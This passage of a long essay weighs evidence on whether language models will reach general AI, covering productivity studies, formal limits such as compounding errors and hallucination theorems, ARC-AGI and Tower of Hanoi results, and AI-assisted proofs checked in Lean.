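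Studies of single tasks give better results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained most. This is stronger evidence than an executive's impression because the researchers measured output, but it covers only one kind of work.

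Gains like these may not reach the company as a whole. ITWeb describes a management report that takes two hours to prepare with AI instead of four. If the same approvals and meetings follow, the company may benefit little from the time saved. The same limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to software. However fast the code gets written, somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and find users for it.

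The evidence for rapid change comes mostly from the AI companies. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix did. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network is of little use until other people join, that Netflix required a subscription, and that sign-ups in the first two months mainly reflect curiosity. They also say that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million users, but this argument is weaker because growth then picked up again. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users, a figure that outsiders can't check.

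AI companies' revenue is harder to attribute to users' curiosity. OpenAI reported annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of about $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. These figures are unaudited.

OpenAI reports that its revenue more than tripled in a year, which suggests that buyers think its products are useful. But their spending doesn't show that they have gained anything yet, and some of the growth may have come from existing customers paying for more. Adoption could therefore be very fast in some firms and slow in the economy as a whole.

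Weak productivity figures can't yet show which side is right, because many optimists expected them too. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* argues that the growth has now begun, but cites Brynjolfsson's warning that the statistics might even dip first while firms reorganised. The two sides' predictions will clearly differ only once the reorganisation has had time to raise productivity.

### Critics of present harms

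Emily Bender, who devised the octopus argument with Koller, and the sociologist Alex Hanna think discussion of general AI is a distraction. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that promises of a machine utopia and warnings of a machine apocalypse are both hype that makes AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are. They say this hype also draws attention away from people the technology harms now, such as artists whose work companies used without permission and low-paid workers who label disturbing material. They are right that these harms don't depend on any forecast. Dutch tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and those families' losses are the same whether or not general AI ever arrives. The claim about distraction is more doubtful. In survey experiments with about 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025)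 found that reading about existential risk made people worry more about it but no less about immediate harms. However, the experiments didn't test how legislators spend their limited time.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more favorable to AI than critics such as Bender and Hanna, though their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), exposed AI products that don't work or do harm. They call themselves enthusiastic early adopters and want institutions to change so that people can benefit from AI, while Bender and Hanna would have people refuse much of it. Watters (2026) rejects even the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. Still, a critic of present harms could accept that AI will spread slowly and want strict rules today. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

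### If AI does the work of adoption

People took a generation to work out the new layout for electric factories. A capable enough AI might do that kind of work itself. It could study a firm's records, write the software that connects old systems, train the staff and supervise other AIs. In Amdahl's formula, this would raise p, the share of the process that AI speeds up. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) writes that they have yet to hear a reason why AI couldn't do any particular thing people do, including managing other AIs. If AI lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings.

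New companies would make this easier. Factory owners kept their shafts because they already had them, but a company founded around AI has nothing to replace. If it can do bookkeeping at a tenth of the usual price, customers can switch to it without reorganising much.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reply that even very advanced AI would not remove such bottlenecks. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, but people would have to change the rules and institutions first.

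The reply that AI could speed up its own adoption works better for some delays than for others. AI could plausibly remove delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour, as when a firm waits months for someone to connect two databases. It can't speed up a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years, unless regulators accept other evidence. Licensing rules are less predictable, because a cheap and reliable system would give people a reason to change them. An estimate of decades could therefore be about right for hospitals but far too long for bookkeeping.

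Narayanan and Kapoor have become clearer about what could prove them wrong. In their 2025 guide, they present their argument as valid even if AI learns to improve itself, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, and the first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. The slow view therefore depends partly on the dispute about LLMs. If Kokotajlo is right that LLMs will soon take over AI research, the historical pattern might stop being a good guide.

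## Whether mathematics sets a limit on language models

Forecasts like Kokotajlo's would be pointless if someone had proved that LLMs cannot do the work. Several researchers have come close to claiming this, using formal arguments. Most of the mathematics is sound, so the disputes are mostly about whether the assumptions describe real systems.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun's argument fits on one line. Suppose every token that an LLM writes has a probability e of taking the text somewhere that no correct answer goes. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

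P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.01, this is about 37% at 100 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide on which LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

According to the same slide, the formula assumes that errors are independent. LeCun has called this a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. It makes a big difference to the result. A model might make no mistakes in nine answers out of ten but get 10% of the tokens wrong in the tenth, perhaps because it doesn't know the subject. Its average error rate would be 1% per token, yet about 90% of its 100-token answers would be correct.

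Dependence can also make matters worse, because a model that reads its own mistake may build on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a toy formula in which the chance of failure at step t is roughly

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1),

where q is the failure rate at the first step and c measures how much earlier errors harm later steps. If q is 1% and c is 0.05, the fiftieth step fails about 11% of the time. The formula is meant as an intuition, and the paper doesn't fit it to data.

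LeCun's formula also assumes that the model can never take a mistake back. A proof in *Faith and Fate* (2023) shows how much this matters. Let r be the chance, at each step, that a computation that has gone wrong gets back on track. In the long run, the computation is on track at most

r / (r + e)

of the time. If e is 1% and r is exactly 10%, the success rate levels off at 91% instead of sinking towards zero. Only when r is zero does it sink all the way, as in LeCun's formula. The proof concerns accidental recovery, which is rare in a task like long multiplication, but a model that checks its work can also recover on purpose.

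The reasoning model that solved the coffee-bean riddle tried "pencil" and "candle" first. If those guesses count as errors, the model recovered from them. If e covers only errors that rule out a correct answer, nobody has shown that it is anywhere near 1%. For a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the final answer right 90% of the time, a constant e would have to be about 1 in 190,000, even if the reasoning contained many visible mistakes. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that a long answer only has to make sense, and many different sequences of words can do that.

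*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that if errors compounded uniformly, sampling several answers would only produce several failures. But on reasoning problems, the most common answer among several samples is often better than a single attempt. LeCun's formula is therefore a good description of a system that can't detect its mistakes, but it doesn't show that LLMs are such systems.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

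The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, the probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be

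log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 0.32

times the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them sinks the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering.

Even if Ord's model were exactly right, it wouldn't limit the length of task that agents could eventually complete. Halving the hazard doubles every horizon, so horizons would double every seven months if the hazard halved every seven months. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% one, so at that pace agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

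A constant hazard fits a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, much less well. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes on the older set of tasks, in a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. From that figure, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but even using the bottom of that interval, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes.

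One explanation is that the hazard falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ),

where λ sets the overall time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With κ = 0.6, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer to 27. Ord had expected its κ to be more like a person's, and was puzzled when the estimate resembled those for other models.

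But the hazard may only appear to fall, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is again about 44 minutes, although its hazard is constant within each task. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the overall failure rate falls once most of the remaining tasks are easy. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

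Tasks do differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs of a task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time. Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

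Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like Hamilton's cannot show whether the hazard really falls within tasks or only appears to fall because some tasks are easier than others. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help, under certain assumptions. Zhao found no evidence in METR's runs that the hazard falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for five leading models on the older task set. The evidence of a rise is fragile because it depends on assuming, among other things, that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length. AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though Zhao reports having checked the proofs.

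METR's method of estimating the 80% horizon is another possible reason for the low figure. METR reads it off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β),

where β is the steepness of the curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6. When the analysis treated every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results had made the headline figure worse.

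METR also found that its software had made all the curves slightly too flat, and corrected this in March 2026, after it had published the figures for Opus 4.5. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, which METR doesn't claim, its 50% and 80% horizons would be 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is almost what Ord first predicted. The curve is also uncertain for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the newer set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five.

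The 27 minutes are therefore poor evidence about how agents fail. GPT-5's consistent successes and failures are better evidence against a single hazard for all tasks, but they don't show what happens within a task. Researchers could find out by testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### Can a model ever stop making things up?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no LLM can avoid hallucinating completely. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Here is a small version with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

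| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so each model is wrong at least once. The full proof does the same for an endless list of models and questions, and a variation makes every model wrong infinitely often.

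The argument works because the "truth" can be any function that a computer could calculate, including one constructed purely to contradict the models. Such a function need not correspond to anything people want to know. The proof assumes nothing about LLMs except that they are computer programs, so it also applies to LeCun's JEPA, to Marcus's hybrids and, if the human brain computes its answers, to people.

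*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need outside aids, such as systems that look up documents. That may be good advice, but an LLM with a searchable library is still a program, so the theorem would apply to it too.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that hallucinations can become as rare as we like if the training data are good and plentiful enough. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. For instance, it might fail on all of the infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone asks those. For obscure subjects, though, the data required could be more than anyone has written.

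Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) gives a more useful bound because it concerns ordinary facts. It relies on a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 5%.

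Now replace the butterflies with statements of people's birthdays. Suppose 20% of those in the training data concern a person whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further true statements would then give a birthday that the data don't contain. Kalai and Vempala consider a model that is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements really occur. It will produce a new birthday about 20% of the time. But nothing in the data tells it which date is right, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Apart from some small correction terms, the bound is

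share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration.

The bound applies to facts that the model can't work out from other facts. It doesn't apply in the same way to arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer to sums that weren't in the model's training data.

A model can also avoid the bound by abstaining. Suppose people ask it for 100 birthdays and it has learned 80 of them. If it must always name a date, it will get about 20 wrong, but if it says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned the answer, it will get none wrong. The proof doesn't apply to this second model because it produces new birthdays less often than they occur, so it isn't calibrated in the required sense. However, 20 people get no answer, and the model has to recognise which birthdays it knows, which is the hard part in practice.

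*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, argues that the usual tests discourage abstaining. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a model with any chance of being right does best by guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of

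0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1,

so the model does better to leave the question blank. With this rule, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

The essayist Ephektikoi (2026), writing with the help of AI, takes these results as evidence that LLMs are a dead end. On this view, falling error rates would count against the claim only if LLMs erred no more often than a good professional. That standard is reasonable, but the theorems can't show that LLMs will fall short of it, because they don't establish a minimum error rate on the questions professionals face.

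### What a transformer can compute

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied which problems a transformer can solve, however well it is trained. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 has 96, whether the prompt is ten words long or a thousand. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the input.

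In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that has to answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, using components that do simple operations such as taking a majority vote. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input.

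Working out where five cups end up after a long list of swaps is probably outside this class. Most experts believe no circuit with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. A large network might still handle every list anyone would give it in practice, since the theorem concerns what happens as the lists grow without limit.

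The limit largely disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps. It can write the order of the cups after each swap, so the next step only has to apply one swap to the latest order. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model can solve problems like this if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These include sorting a list, finding the shortest route between two places, and most other calculations that computer scientists consider practical.

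So a critic can't use the 2023 result against a reasoning model. But the 2024 result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Writing out steps also brings back compounding errors. If a model tracks 10,000 swaps and can't correct mistakes, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step to get the right answer 90% of the time. The model would do better to write a short program that tracks the cups and let the harness run it.

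### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue much more broadly that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, whether or not the system is an LLM. By intractable, they mean that the resources needed grow so fast that no realistic computer could supply them. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and has perfect examples of what people do in various situations. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour at least somewhat more often than chance.

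Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if a fast method could always do this, it could also solve NP-hard problems. Someone could rewrite such a problem as a set of situations and behaviours, give it to the learning method and get the solution from the result. Almost all experts believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. If they are right, no fast method can always succeed at the engineer's task either.

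Michael Guerzhoy, who also answered the octopus argument, thinks the error in van Rooij and colleagues' proof lies in the word "always". In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that they claim a result about human behaviour, but their proof requires the method to work for any data that a fast program could generate. Human behaviour is only one source of data, and it is highly structured. For example, people avoid obstacles, answer the question they heard and usually do roughly what they did last time.

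A problem can be hard in general but manageable in the cases that arise in practice. If the labels on photographs could depend on the pixels in any way, no fast method could always learn to predict them. Networks can still learn to recognise cats because cats resemble one another. Similarly, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points because their case was far from the worst possible one.

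Van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that human cognition is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved general AI to be inevitable. But to repair the proof, they would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to show that learning it is as hard as learning arbitrary data. Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to any proof of this kind.

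### What the theorems exclude

The theorems show that no program can answer every possible question correctly, and that no calibrated model can state new facts as often as they occur without sometimes being wrong about them. If the experts' conjectures hold, it is also true that no transformer can solve long sequential problems without writing anything down, and that no fast method can learn from every possible dataset. None of the usual definitions of general AI requires any of these abilities, and people don't have them either.

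The theorems also do little to support LeCun's case for JEPA over LLMs. The diagonal and intractability arguments would apply to both. His own formula and the limit on transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps are more specific to LLMs, but they are much weaker objections when a model can write out its reasoning and correct it. Experiments are needed to determine how often a model makes a mistake it can't recover from, whether it can tell what it doesn't know, and whether training finds the solutions that a transformer could in principle represent.

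## Whether language models solve problems that are new to them

One useful experiment is to give a model a problem that nobody has solved, because the answer can't be in its training data. In March 2025 LeCun told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that LLMs would become systems with a gigantic memory and good retrieval, not systems that could invent solutions to new problems. Amodei had predicted the opposite in a 2024 essay. He listed proving unsolved theorems among the things powerful AI would be able to do, and he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026.

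Problems can be more or less new. A familiar school exercise with different numbers is barely new, and a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule is newer. An open problem in mathematics may need an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Chollet published his first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The competition allows two attempts. One of the simpler rules works like this, with X for a coloured square:

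```
Input        Output

X . X        . X   . . .   X . X
. X .        . X .   . . .   . X .
. . .        . . .   . . .   . . .

. . .   X . X   . . .
             . . .   . X .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .

             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
             . . .   . . .   . . .
```

Each coloured square becomes a copy of the whole input, and each empty square becomes an empty block. Most people work out this rule quickly, even if they have never seen it before. The organisers keep the test puzzles hidden so that a model can't pass by memorising the answers.

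Chollet expected LLMs to do badly, and for years they did. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He didn't consider it general AI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he predicted that o3 might score below 30% on a harder version of the test.

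He was right about that. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that often combine several rules, and the public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on it. But by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games in March 2026. A player has to explore the game, build a model of how it works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score for each level is roughly

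(actions a person needs / actions the model needs)²,

with a maximum of 1. A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. People can solve every game. The best model scored about 0.5% at the launch, although with this formula a very low score can include some levels that the model completed clumsily.

OpenAI attributed the low scores partly to the official harness. According to The Decoder, that harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarised older parts of the conversation. ARC Prize replied that it used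 the same setup for every developer, without special settings, to keep the comparison fair.

This is also why Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness but 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. In the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times faster with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

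The standard score is better for comparing models, but the adapter score seems fair too for deciding whether a system can master an unfamiliar game, since people also remember what they were just thinking and the adapter gives the model no information about the games. Astra didn't win by trying everything. ARC Prize found that raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted the standard score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned longer about each one.

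ARC Prize also found that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic models, writing down the rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state of the game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after years of arguing for symbolic world models, but said the key question was how robust the ability is. The result supports his view that symbols help, but it counts against the stronger claim that researchers have to build them in, because Astra seems to have devised its own notation.

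The models of the day scored near zero when each of the three versions appeared, as critics would expect if each success depended on practice with a particular format. Defenders can point to faster progress on each new version. A leading score of around 85% or more took five years on the first, eleven months on the second and less than six months on the third, if we count the adapter. The score on the day a new format appears is the most informative, because developers can train for a format once they have seen it.

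### The Tower of Hanoi at ten discs

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, a row of checkers that have to swap sides, a river crossing with rules about who may be left with whom, and stacks of blocks to rearrange. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

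In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed by ten discs, which require at least 1,023 moves. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method hardly helped. Marcus wrote about the study in "A knockout blow for LLMs?" and said it confirmed what he had argued since 1998.

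Alex Lawsen replied, partly as a joke, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude as his co-author. He correctly objected that Apple had marked models as wrong on river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution. He also objected that a model might fail because it couldn't fit all the moves into its answer. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 discs.

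The output limit explains failures only on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. At about ten tokens a move, a ten-disc solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed Claude. The limit would start to matter at around 13 discs, or earlier if the model also rehearsed the moves in its reasoning. Small errors are a better explanation for the failure at ten discs. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete the required 1,023 moves only 36% of the time.

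The Tower of Hanoi is a test of careful execution, since its solution is in many textbooks and isn't new to any model. The river crossing is better evidence for the critics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about a hundred correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a river crossing that needs only 11. The river crossing was probably much rarer in its training data, at least at that size.

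The models that collapsed at ten discs were from early 2025. Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small LLM, told it the strategy and took votes among several answers. The LLM chose the moves, though a critic can fairly say that the surrounding software did much of the organising. The study shows that errors need not accumulate if a system catches them as they occur.

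### The mathematics of 2026

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that might take a specialist weeks to solve and whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch released the set in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. The mathematician Terence Tao said in November 2024 that for at least several years AI would probably be unable to solve the hardest problems in the original FrontierMath set, which came before Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which is one reason for caution.

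Open problems have no known answers that could have leaked into a model's training data. Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and Epoch has tested models on a set of those still unsolved, with a fixed budget for each attempt. The success rate was low. This result is useful because news coverage reports the problems that AI solves but rarely mentions how many it tried.

Still, in May AI disproved a conjecture of Erdős's that had been open for 80 years, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and several independent mathematicians confirmed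 the result.

In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations. De Toffoli and Duede call OpenAI's result a proof, while Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* says only that OpenAI claimed its AI had helped solve part of the problem. It puts the effort at $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. The announcement started an argument about how much of the credit belonged to human mathematicians. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate paper claiming that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their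 hardest problems* noted that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends.

That same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers s with a real part above 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s by a standard method. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would tightly limit how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average pattern.

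In August, Anthropic had already reported that Claude had raised the proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, told Scientific American that month that he saw no way to get from approaches like these to a proof of the hypothesis itself. Even 100% would not have been enough, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of an infinite set, as square numbers do among the whole numbers. By late November, Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. His earlier remark may have been accurate about the methods in the August paper, but the full proof followed within months.

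### What a Lean check proves

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It states a theorem and gives every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the steps, or on how many wrong attempts came before them.

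The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one people care about. A file could define "zeta" as an easier function and then prove a worthless theorem about it. People have to check the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. In this case they could compare them with a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before anyone had a proof to fit to it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

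A proof could also rely on an unproved assumption added as an axiom. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recompiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

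The remaining concern is a bug in Lean itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of Lean's proof-checking kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Several of these checkers accepted the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) adds that two of them have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

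Clay's rules for the prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute was still undecided on 4 December, when Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) described the mixed reaction.

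Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says a written version would run to 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, so they don't think this one counts. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but a system that finds a correct argument has still solved the problem. Understanding the proof matters to the dispute about LLMs because, until mathematicians can follow it, they can't say how much of it is new and how much is a very long combination of known ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation, and others are working on shorter versions.

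### How much the mathematician contributed

Alpöge is an accomplished number theorist. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He and Claude worked for about six weeks. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry information from one family of functions to another, and Claude suggested making the chain's length equal to the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics, and that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

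The August result involved much less human help. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its work, while Anthropic's staff did little more than encourage it. The result fell well short of the full hypothesis. Alpöge's guidance may explain the difference between this result and the November work, but a better model could also explain some of it, since the November work used an internal version of Claude. Researchers would have to run the same model without Alpöge, and perhaps with a less expert partner, to separate the two effects.

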